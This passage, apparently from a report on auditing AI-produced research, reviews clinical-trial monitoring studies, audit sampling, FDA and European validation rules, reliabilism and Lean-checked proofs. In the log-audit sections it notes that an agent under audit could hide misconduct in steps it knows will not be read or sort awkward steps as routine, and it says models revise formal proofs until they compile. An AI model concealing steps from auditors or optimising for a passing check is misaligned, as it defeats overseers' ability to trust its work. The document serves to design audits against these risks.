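Independent auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored then checked the files of 1,618 patients for major violations that nobody had corrected. They found at least one for 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under lighter monitoring. After the researchers adjusted for differences between trials and sites, the two approaches did about equally well. They calculated that extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a major violation by at most 8.2 percentage points, although its monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site.

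The researchers expected violations in 5% to 10% of patients. They blamed the much higher rates partly on needlessly complicated protocol rules. Some of the "major" violations were also less alarming than they sound. Of 292 problems with consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature. Monitors got many consent problems fixed, but neither approach seemed to prevent new ones, since patients who joined later had no fewer violations.

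Extensive monitoring did look better in one respect. Among serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all, 18% remained unreported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under lighter monitoring. This was a side result, and the researchers did not adjust it for differences between trials. But like the figures from Sheetz and colleagues, it suggests that visits are most useful for finding what someone left out.

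A French study, OPTIMON, was less favourable to lighter checking. Klatte, whose doctoral thesis contains the full review, reports that major problems remained for 40% of participants under risk-based monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The analysis covered only 759 participants at 68 sites and could not rule out a difference of up to 22%, twice the margin the researchers had agreed to tolerate. OPTIMON therefore did not show that lighter monitoring was as good, though it did not show that it was worse either.

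Cochrane combined the two studies and estimated that major problems were 1.03 times as common under lighter monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers were moderately certain that lighter monitoring is not inferior. That is a reasonable reading of the estimate, but the interval includes increases of up to a third in the number of patients with a major problem. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, where its plan called for nearly full monitoring.

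*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) tested whether sites needed routine visits in START, an HIV trial with 4,371 participants at 196 sites. Every site had central monitoring and checks by its own staff, and a randomly chosen group also received annual visits. Monitoring found major problems for 6.4% of participants at visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits cost an extra $2,035,392. If about half the participants were at visited sites, that is roughly $36,000 for each additional participant found to have a major problem.

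### Choosing where to look

A sponsor that makes fewer visits has to choose the sites well. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports the TEMPER study, which tested the warning signs, called triggers, that three British cancer trials were using. Triggers included returning fewer than 80% of the expected forms, leaving many queries unanswered, and reporting unusually many or few serious adverse events. Each time a trial team chose a site because of its triggers, the researchers also visited a similar site with few or none.

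Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem on 88.1% of the 42 triggered visits and 81.0% of the 42 comparison visits, so the triggers did little to separate bad sites from good ones. Many of the problems were delays in asking patients to consent again after minor changes to the information about side effects. Excluding these delays, the figures were 85.7% and 59.5%. An independent committee had recommended this second comparison before the first analysis, so the researchers did not pick it for its result. Even by this comparison, the triggers were not a very good way to select sites, because about 60% of the sites they passed over had serious problems.

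Statistical warning signs did better in a smaller study, *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (2015). According to Klatte, monitors found major problems at 11 of 12 sites that central statistics had flagged and at two of nine others that regional staff had suspected. The study covered only 21 sites in a single trial, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

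### Whether more checking changed the conclusions

Most of these studies counted deviations. Brosteanu and colleagues state that they did not design ADAMON to test whether the violations made the trials' results less reliable. In START, the extra visits uncovered no fraud, no altered data and no participants with inadequate consent, and Cochrane judged that none of the problems missed without visits seriously affected the trial's validity. Stenning and colleagues saw no sign of systematic problems that would undermine the results of the three cancer trials.

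Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues addressed the question more directly in *The value of source data verification*, which compared fully verified data from a cancer trial with the unverified data. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, the errors were mostly random copying mistakes, and correcting them affected one secondary analysis but not the main conclusions. Full verification also missed four ineligible patients.

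More recent evidence comes from a Covid-19 trial that ran from July 2020 to May 2022 without any in-person monitoring. A US government funder then asked for extensive retrospective verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, the analysis published in October 2025, favours good data entry over later checking. The test is weaker because the sites at first had a say in which patients' records the monitors verified, so a site could have steered them away from its worst files.

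More checking usually found more deviations, but the few researchers who looked at whether these changed the conclusions found little effect. Randomised trials are partly protected against copying errors. If staff miscopy blood pressures equally often in both groups, the errors add noise but don't favour either treatment. An error that affects the groups differently can bias the result. In the COPD trial that *JAMA* retracted, one line of code swapped the groups and reversed the result. Source data verification would probably have missed it, because every case report form could have matched its patient's file.

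### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who checks a random sample and finds nothing wrong can calculate how many defects might remain. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records are defective. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the defect rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

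*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Dividing 3 by the number of records gives a quick estimate. The bound on the 96 unsuccessful challengers in the Discovery Certification Protocol came from the same formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05 for 99% confidence.

| Clean records in the sample | 95% upper bound on the defect rate | Chance that the sample includes one particular record out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
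| 59 | 4.95% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

The upper bound on the defect rate barely depends on the length of the log. If a sample of 299 steps has no defects, the bound is about 1% whether the log has 10,000 steps or a million. But a 1% defect rate in a log of 10,000 steps still means 100 defective steps.

The formula assumes that the auditor chose the records at random and would recognise any defect. An auditor who recognises only half of the defects has to double the upper limit on the defect rate, so 59 clean records would support a limit of about 10% instead of 5%. This matters for automated auditors because even the best models in one test found fewer than half of the mismatches between papers and code.

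The formula also stops applying once the auditor finds a defect. With one defect among 59 records, the bound rises to about 7.8%. To bring it back to 5%, the auditor would have to check 93 records in total and find no other defect. The auditor could instead check every record in any batch whose sample contains too many errors, as factories do with their products. *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) simulated this for clinical data and found that it could greatly reduce the work while keeping the data acceptably accurate.

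### Why the decisive step escapes a random sample

The last column of the table shows the limit of random sampling. If the conclusion depends on one altered record among 10,000, a random sample of 300 will include that record only 3% of the time. The auditor would have to read 9,500 records to have a 95% chance of catching it. If 23 records were altered, a sample of 300 would still have about an even chance of missing them all. Sampling estimates how common defects are, which is useful when many small errors add up, but a conclusion can depend on a step that occurs only once.

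Errors with a common cause are another difficulty. Suppose an AI agent testing Cashmeran on cells misreads the plate layout at step 212 of 10,000 and counts some untreated wells as treated. Thousands of later steps use the wrong layout, which makes every number in the report wrong. But each of those steps correctly processes the information it receives, so an auditor who checks them one by one will pass them all.

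Sampling can catch such an error if the auditor samples the right thing. In the COPD trial, checking a single patient's group label would have exposed the swap, while checking a random sample of lines from the program would probably have missed it. For Cashmeran, the auditor should pick wells at random and follow each one from the original plate record to the final table.

Reading steps in blocks also weakens a sample. Suppose the log has 50 sessions, and the vendor changed the model during five of them. An auditor who reads 100 steps in each of three randomly chosen sessions has a 72% chance of missing all five affected sessions. If the steps in a session tend to share the same faults, the sample gives little more information than three independent observations. Spreading the 300 steps across all the sessions would fix this.

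Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. A person or an agent that knows which steps the auditor will read can hide misconduct in the others, so the auditor should draw the sample only after the laboratory has sealed the log. Sampling also fails when a forger has made the records agree with each other, as former employees of LPT Hamburg described, unless the auditor compares each sampled record with one the forger did not control.

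### How to read a log of 10,000 steps

The trial evidence and the arithmetic both favour reading the few steps that can change the conclusion in full, and sampling the rest. For the Cashmeran experiment, an auditor might divide the log like this:

| Part of the log | How much to read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, the protocol and every change to it | All | They determine which result counts |
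| Steps that drop, relabel or replace data | All | One of them can reverse the result |
| The list of analyses and the choice of which to report | All | The winning analysis does not reveal the losing ones |
| Errors and the steps just after them | All | Agents often switch to an easier method when something fails |
| The final calculation and the sentence that reports it | All | A correct number can still support a wrong claim |
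| Routine steps, such as reading plates and converting files | A random sample of each type | There are too many to read, and small independent errors tend to average out |

To find the decisive steps, the auditor can work backwards from the reported claim through the provenance record, asking at each step whether a different choice could have changed the answer. Sometimes a quick calculation is enough to tell. In the earlier example, restoring the dropped reading of 60 changed the reduction in receptor activity from 4% to 13%, so that exclusion is one of the steps to read in full. If reversing a choice hardly changes the result, the auditor can group that step with those to be sampled.

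The agent under audit should not do this sorting, since it could put an awkward step among the routine ones. Separate software can sort most steps by what they did, for example by listing every command that deleted rows from a data file. The random sample also tests the sorting. If the auditor finds a decisive step among the supposedly routine ones, someone needs to redo the sorting.

An auditor who only works backwards from the claim will miss any experiment that the agent left out, so the auditor should also choose some plates from the plate reader's own list and look for them in the report. Simple statistics on the whole log can also help, as they do in the central monitoring of clinical trials. Repeat measurements that agree too well, or an experiment that finished faster than the equipment allows, deserve a closer look.

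Suppose the log has 150 decisive steps and four types of routine step, and the auditor checks every decisive step and a sample of 59 routine steps of each type. Reading these 386 steps at five minutes each would take about 32 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole log. If all of them followed the protocol, the auditor can state that no decisive step violated it and, with 95% confidence for each routine type, that fewer than 5% of the steps of that type violated it.

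An AI auditor could read all 10,000 steps and flag the suspicious ones for a person, but the person should also read some of the unflagged steps. In TEMPER, the trial teams had sensible reasons for their triggers, and nobody knew how poorly the triggers worked until monitors visited sites that had not set them off. If the unflagged steps turn out to have as many problems as the flagged ones, the person should widen the search.

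## Validating the AI system for a stated use

Reading the Cashmeran log selectively would still take about 32 hours, so a laboratory that ran the same agent on a thousand chemicals would need about 32,000 hours of reading. The alternative is to certify the agent rather than each run. Hospitals do this with thermometers. Someone tests the thermometer against known temperatures, and nurses then trust it without checking every reading. Mathematicians treat a validated proof checker in much the same way.

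Validating an AI system for a stated use means testing it on questions with known answers and then relying on it for questions of the same kind. The test provides the outside evidence about the method that a study's own files lack. Each run still needs an audit, but a much shorter one. The auditor confirms that the laboratory used the tested version and settings, that the input data were sound, and that the question was of a kind the test covered, which is harder to confirm than it sounds.

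### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guide to validating an AI model for a stated use. It covers models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery. A sponsor has to establish a model's credibility, meaning evidence-based trust in its performance for one context of use, and has to establish it again before using the model for another purpose.

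The FDA illustrates the method with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to pick out people who can safely go home.

In step 1, the sponsor defines the question of interest, here which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay. In step 2, it defines the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and that prediction alone will determine who goes home.

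Step 3 is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. Model risk depends on model influence, which is how much the model's evidence counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA rates the two separately and combines them in a matrix rather than multiplying them. Model risk is high for Drug A. Influence is high because the model decides alone, and consequence is high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment.

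In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks how full the vials of Drug B are. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium. Even a partial product check therefore reduces how much validation the model needs.

The FDA stops both examples there because the right tests depend on the details of each project. The numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

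In step 4, the sponsor writes a plan that describes the model, its training data and how the sponsor will test it. The test data must be independent of the data used to build the model, and a high-risk model must meet stricter criteria. Suppose 2% of participants have the reaction. Overall accuracy would be a useless criterion, since a model that sent everybody home would be right 98% of the time. The sponsor instead commits to showing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% of the people the model sends home will have the reaction.

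In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan by running the model on 1,000 participants from a separate trial, 20 of whom had the reaction. The model labels 600 participants low-risk, including one of the 20 who had the reaction.

In step 6, the sponsor reports the results and any departures from the plan, such as leaving out participants with a missing blood test. The model caught 19 of the 20 reactions, but the one it missed was among 600 people, which puts the 95% upper bound on the reaction rate at about 0.8%, so the model fails. With no reactions in that group, the bound would have been just under 0.5% and the model would have passed.

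Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it is not, the FDA lists several ways forward:

- The sponsor can bring in other evidence so that the model no longer decides alone, perhaps a doctor's assessment.
- It can test the model more rigorously or add development data.
- It can add controls, such as keeping people who leave within a few minutes of the hospital.
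- It can change the modelling approach.
- It can narrow the context of use or give it up.

Testing more people until the bound drops below 0.5% would be legitimate only if the plan had provided for it. The sponsor would need about 950 low-risk participants in total, with no second reaction.

The FDA does not seem to have finalised the draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in June 2026, and no final version appears in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, whose latest entries date from October 20, 2026. A search for one should also include "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order (FDA, 2026). Staff changes may have slowed the work. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had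 all left. A final version would still be only a recommendation, so sponsors could use another approach that met the law.

### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

European regulators have proposed stricter limits on which models a company may validate at all. *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the rules of good manufacturing practice (GMP), which govern how companies make medicines. PIC/S, an association of the authorities that inspect drug factories, issued the draft for consultation jointly with the European Commission.

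The draft covers AI models in critical applications, where a mistake could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in these applications. They may use such models elsewhere if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

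For the permitted models, PIC/S sets out testing rules that an auditor of AI research could borrow. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must first measure how well its human inspectors do. The people who train the model must never have had access to the test data, and the manufacturer records how many times it has used those data. Test data must include every relevant subgroup, with enough cases in each for a statistically sound result. If the model has low confidence in an answer, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided".

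Determinism lets an auditor rerun the model and expect exactly the output in the log, but it does not make the model more accurate. Suppose a deterministic model misjudges the same 1% of vials every time, while a variable model misjudges any given vial on 1% of its runs, at random. Running each model three times and taking the majority answer would cut the variable model's error rate to about 0.03% but leave the deterministic model's at 1%. Real language models fall in between, because they tend to repeat some of their mistakes.

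Caution is warranted because nobody can test a language model on more than a small fraction of what it might receive and produce. MedTech Dive raises this problem in an article on an FDA discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. In the paper, the FDA raises the possibility of assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The analogy is limited because examiners have long experience of how people who pass medical exams go on to treat patients, and nobody has comparable experience with a new AI model.

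The final version of Annex 22 may not keep the draft's exclusion of language models. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many consultation respondents opposed a categorical ban and wanted rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether there are critical decisions for which no safeguards would be enough. The annex was still a draft on November 4, when the trade site Pharmaceutical Online published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The agency had received about 1,300 comments and expected a final text by the end of the year.

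### Whether a reliable method is enough

Validation lets people rely on a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the classic defence of such reliance in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). On his theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics.

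Goldman added two conditions that matter for AI. A process that starts from other beliefs, such as reasoning, needs only to be conditionally reliable, meaning its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are. A toxicity model can meet this condition and still mislead an official if someone enters the wrong molecule. A belief also loses its justification if another reliable process was available that would have led the person to drop it. The model's track record therefore does not justify an official's belief about Cashmeran if the official could easily have ordered a good laboratory test that would have contradicted the model.

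Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their computational reliabilism says that researchers can be justified in believing the results of a simulation too complex for any human to follow, as long as the simulation is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match real measurements, agreement between models with different assumptions, the history of similar methods, including the failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the view to medical AI.

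Laurence BonJour attacked reliabilism in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) with the story of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. Norman correctly believes that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational because, from his own point of view, Norman has no reason to hold it. An official who trusts an untested AI system that happens to be reliable is in the same position. Durán and Formanek can answer that researchers should have evidence of reliability. But then much of the justification comes from that evidence, so it seems right for whoever has to sign to examine who ran the tests and on which cases.

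Another objection is that a high success rate can hide a bad reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who sent them home on that advice could have killed them. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not inspect it to see whether it had learned the same pattern or others like it.

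Drug A could have the same problem. All the earlier participants were in hospital, and nurses may have treated some of them at the first warning signs, before the full reaction developed. The data would show no reaction for those people, and the model could learn to send similar people home. A test on another trial with the same monitoring would not reveal the mistake. PIC/S partly addresses this by asking manufacturers to record which features drove a model's decisions and to review them before approving the test. An expert could then notice a suspicious feature, though this does not make the whole model understandable.

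Only independently checked findings count toward an AI system's record of reliability. If scientists have accepted 1,000 of a system's findings but independently checked only 20, its record consists of those 20.

### Which success rate applies

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a deeper problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Reliability is a property of a type of process, because a single event either yields a true belief or does not. But every event belongs to many types. When Smith looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree, she is using her eyes, identifying a tree, and identifying a nearby maple on a sunny afternoon. Each of these types has its own success rate. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose among them, and so had not said which beliefs are justified.

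An AI system has the same problem. Suppose it answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, but 100 of the questions are unlike most of its training data:

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

All three rates are correct. A developer could honestly advertise the overall rate of 95%, although 82% of the errors come from a tenth of the questions. A new discovery probably belongs among the unfamiliar questions, so the 59% rate on those questions is a better guide to it than the overall rate.

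The system's 95% accuracy rate may still be too high an estimate for the answers people pay most attention to, which are the surprising ones. Suppose that only 10 of the 950 correct answers would surprise an expert, while half of the 50 wrong ones would. Of those 35 surprising answers, 10, or 29%, would be correct.

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a statistical way to choose the group of cases over which to measure reliability. His method divides the cases until no further relevant division would change the success rate within a group, then uses the broadest such group. Here that would mean separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and perhaps dividing the unfamiliar ones again. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that this either gives no definite answer or divides the cases too finely. If any division is allowed, the right answers can be separated from the wrong ones,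 and every group is then 100% or 0% reliable.

An auditor can avoid that extreme by using only features known before the answer, such as the type of molecule, and by stopping when the groups become too small to measure. A test of 500 typical questions would estimate the overall rate of 95% to within about 2 percentage points. But it would include only about 50 unfamiliar questions, so the estimate of 59% for those could be off by 14 points either way. To measure performance on unfamiliar questions, the tester has to include far more of them than would come up in normal use.

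A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that failed when it was moved to a different kind of site. A European drug company built the tool to rate the seriousness of deviations in its factories, and people on the quality team approved each rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. When the company used it at a packaging site, it did not find familiar words such as "sterile" and rated every deviation medium or low, though some should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared several months of ratings by site. A success rate from the sterile site was weak evidence of how well the tool would work in packaging.

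For a new finding, a signatory should ask for the success rate on the narrowest group of similar questions that someone has tested properly. If nobody has tested a similar group, the rate is unknown, and quoting the overall 95% would be misleading.

### When the validation lapses

A test result applies to the combination tested, including the model, prompt, tools and settings. Changing a prompt from "list possible hazards" to "list confirmed hazards" could make an agent miss many more hazards, even though the model is the same.

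Under the draft annex, PIC/S would require manufacturers to document every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and decide whether to retest. They would have to fully justify any decision not to retest. The FDA says the response should depend on the size of the change and its effect on performance, and that some changes may require retraining and retesting.

An updated system still needs a retest even if its average accuracy improves. Suppose an update raises the number of correct answers on 900 familiar questions from 891 to 898 but lowers it on 100 unfamiliar questions from 59 to 54. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 95.2%, but the system gets worse at the unfamiliar questions, which matter most for discovery.

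The retest also needs fresh questions. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 prompts on the same 100 test questions, and each prompt has a true success rate of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would probably score about 95% by luck. Prompts for one model tend to share errors, which reduces the effect, but choosing the best prompt on the test questions still inflates its score, so it is useful to record how often anyone has used the test data.

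An AI system can change without the laboratory doing anything. A vendor may update a model that runs on its own servers, and Katten notes that device makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. An agent that searches the web receives different material each month, even if its model is frozen. If it keeps notes from earlier tasks, it also changes with use. The laboratory can fix the model version, save copies of the sources and clear the notes between runs, though this may make the agent less useful.

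The questions an AI research system is asked can also change. After trouble at a packaging site, a company described in Pharmaceutical Online began requiring an assessment and a formal change before its tool could be used at a site it had not been trained on. An AI research system would need a similar rule for moving from questions about, say, hormone receptors to questions about liver injury.

### Testing where nobody knows the answer

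All of this assumes that the tester has known answers to compare with the system's. Few such answers exist at the edge of a field, and an AI model's training data may already include them.

One way around this is to test the system on discoveries made after its training ended, much as DeepDILI's developers tested it on later drugs. But this only covers discoveries people have already made and confirmed, which may be easier than those still to be made. Testers can also invent problems, as Luo and colleagues did with rows of coloured shapes. They then know the right answer for certain, but an invented rule about triangles may have little in common with how a cell responds to a chemical.

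The most direct method is to pick some of the system's new findings at random and pay for a product check of each. If laboratories test 30 findings and confirm 24, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. This is evidence about new findings, and each further check adds to it, but it covers only the kinds of finding that laboratories can check. A signatory who applies the 80% to a finding that nobody can check has to assume that the system does about as well on such findings, and the 30 tests cannot show whether it does.

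## Machine-checked proofs and re-run analyses

A system's success rate matters less when a computer can check part of the finding itself. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, and anyone with the data and code can recompute a reported number. Someone still has to audit the check, because the computer may have checked something other than what the author claimed.

### What Lean checks

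Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A mathematician or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in that language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Many projects build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

How the author found the proof does not matter. Eigner and colleagues point out that an error in the search for a proof can make the check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass. An AI model that is often wrong can therefore still produce a reliable proof.

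When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. An auditor still has to check for gaps, extra axioms, and a formal statement that means something different from the claimed result. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved, and the file still compiles with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the theorem. One Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and also exposes any "sorry". Eigner and colleagues count a result as proved only if the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This check takes minutes, but judging what the formal statement means requires someone who knows the subject.

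That judgement is easier for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts concluded that the formalisation worked. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read its short statement and the definitions behind it, and rely on the kernel to check the proof.

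A textbook contains thousands of statements, and each could be wrong in its own way. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had reported that 56% of that book's target statements were formalised, but the user could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checking that the translations preserved the original meaning.

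AI formalisation has improved a lot since then. In November the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is tens of thousands of pages long. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the company's work. The kernel probably checks long proofs like this one more reliably than any human referee.

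### From claim to verdict

Eigner and colleagues divide every mechanical check into a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is the output, such as "proof accepted". A reliable tool gives a trustworthy verdict about the artefact, but it does nothing to close the fidelity gap between the claim and the artefact.

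One small test of this approach used the claim that the largest value of *xe⁻ˣ* for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if the author was rounding and false if the author meant exactly 0.37. The AI agent running the check had instructions not to guess, so it tested both readings. Lean proved the rounded version and disproved the exact one, but only the author can say which was meant.

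An artefact such as a machine-checked proof can match the statement of a claim without matching the author's argument for it. That is enough for an official who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but a referee who wants to know whether the written proof is right needs the argument to match too.

Bastounis and colleagues show the difference with a deliberately bad proof of a true theorem, that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*, which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*. Lean accepted the result, so the theorem had a valid formal proof even though the written proof was still wrong.

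This happens because developers often judge success by whether the code compiles. The model revises its translation until it compiles in Lean, and a translation that repairs the author's mistake is at least as likely to compile as a faithful one.

An auditor can look for mismatches by translating the formal statement literally into ordinary language and comparing it with the paper. The auditor can also remove a condition and run the check again. The expression above is −9 at *x* = −2, so the theorem is false without the condition *x* ≥ −1. If Lean still accepted the proof after the auditor deleted that condition, the formal statement could not be the one in the paper.

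Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it looks. In Eigner and colleagues' example, the same AI model wrote the code for Lean and two other mathematics programs, so it could have misread the claim the same way all three times. Eigner and colleagues have not yet measured how many mismatches their method finds.

### A mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI's AI-generated proof that blow-up is possible comes with a paper and a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the formalisation and found that they differ in places.

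One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns reversing a derivative. *N* differentiates a function *F* in a fixed direction, and *N⁻¹* undoes this. The lemma limits how large the result can be, given the size of *F*. If ‖*F*‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value of *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, the two versions are:

- Paper: ‖*N⁻¹F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N⁻¹F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

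*C* and *K* are constants that do not depend on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of *F*. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms of the Lean series shrink faster, which requires the extra derivative.

In a second case, a bound on the effect of pressure, both the formula and the argument behind it differ.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. The functions in Lemma 8.6 have derivatives of every order, so the extra derivative evidently caused no problem. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible can ignore the mismatch, but it matters to a mathematician who uses Lemma 8.6 for another problem, because Lean did not check the version in the paper.

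### Why no algorithm can always settle fidelity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a faithful translation exists, because some definitions may not define anything.

Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number, counting from 0, for which *x + y = n* has no solution in whole numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *n* does not exist, because *x = n, y = 0* always solves the equation. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it makes *n* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1. Lean then accepts the theorem, even though the textbook's *r* is undefined.

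It is easy to see that *n* does not exist here, but the general case is much harder:

1. For any computer program, there is an equation with nine unknowns that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. This follows from earlier work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions.
2. A smallest *n* with no solution therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
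3. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop on a given input. Finding out whether it runs forever on *any* input is harder still. Even a device that answered Turing's question could only test the inputs one after another, and if the program stopped on all of them, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method gets around this.
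4. A translator that always either translated faithfully or correctly refused would have to answer this question, so no such translator can exist.

The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text, but people can still check a particular translation, and in most papers the defined objects clearly exist. A laboratory could also require a separate Lean proof that each object exists. The translator would then sometimes fail to translate a sound definition, but it could not insert a default value unnoticed.

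Eigner and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a human has to stay involved. This is convincing for ambiguous wording, as with 0.37, because the author knows what they meant, but less so for definitions like the one above, because people have no known method for the hardest cases either.

### The October 2026 release

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on October 6, 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts in 372 families.

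About 42% of the main results came with Lean formalisations. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports 300 such results across the 719 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. According to the release notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The two groups need different audits. For an unformalised result, someone has to read the proof, and a sign error is easy to miss. For a formalised one, the kernel has already checked the proof, so an expert can focus on the statement. But nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release on October 10. By then another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

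Leech and colleagues also report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. In statistics, many unreported attempts are a warning sign because one may succeed by luck, but a complete Lean proof is just as valid after 4,000 attempts as after one. The failures do matter for the unformalised results. If 1% of the roughly 3,600 failed attempts had produced a wrong proof that looked right, there would be about 36 such proofs, enough to make up a tenth of the 372 problems.

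The release gives auditors little to check about the process. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, an auditor has a manuscript and perhaps a Lean file, but no record of how the model arrived at the proof.

### The audit of ten earlier results

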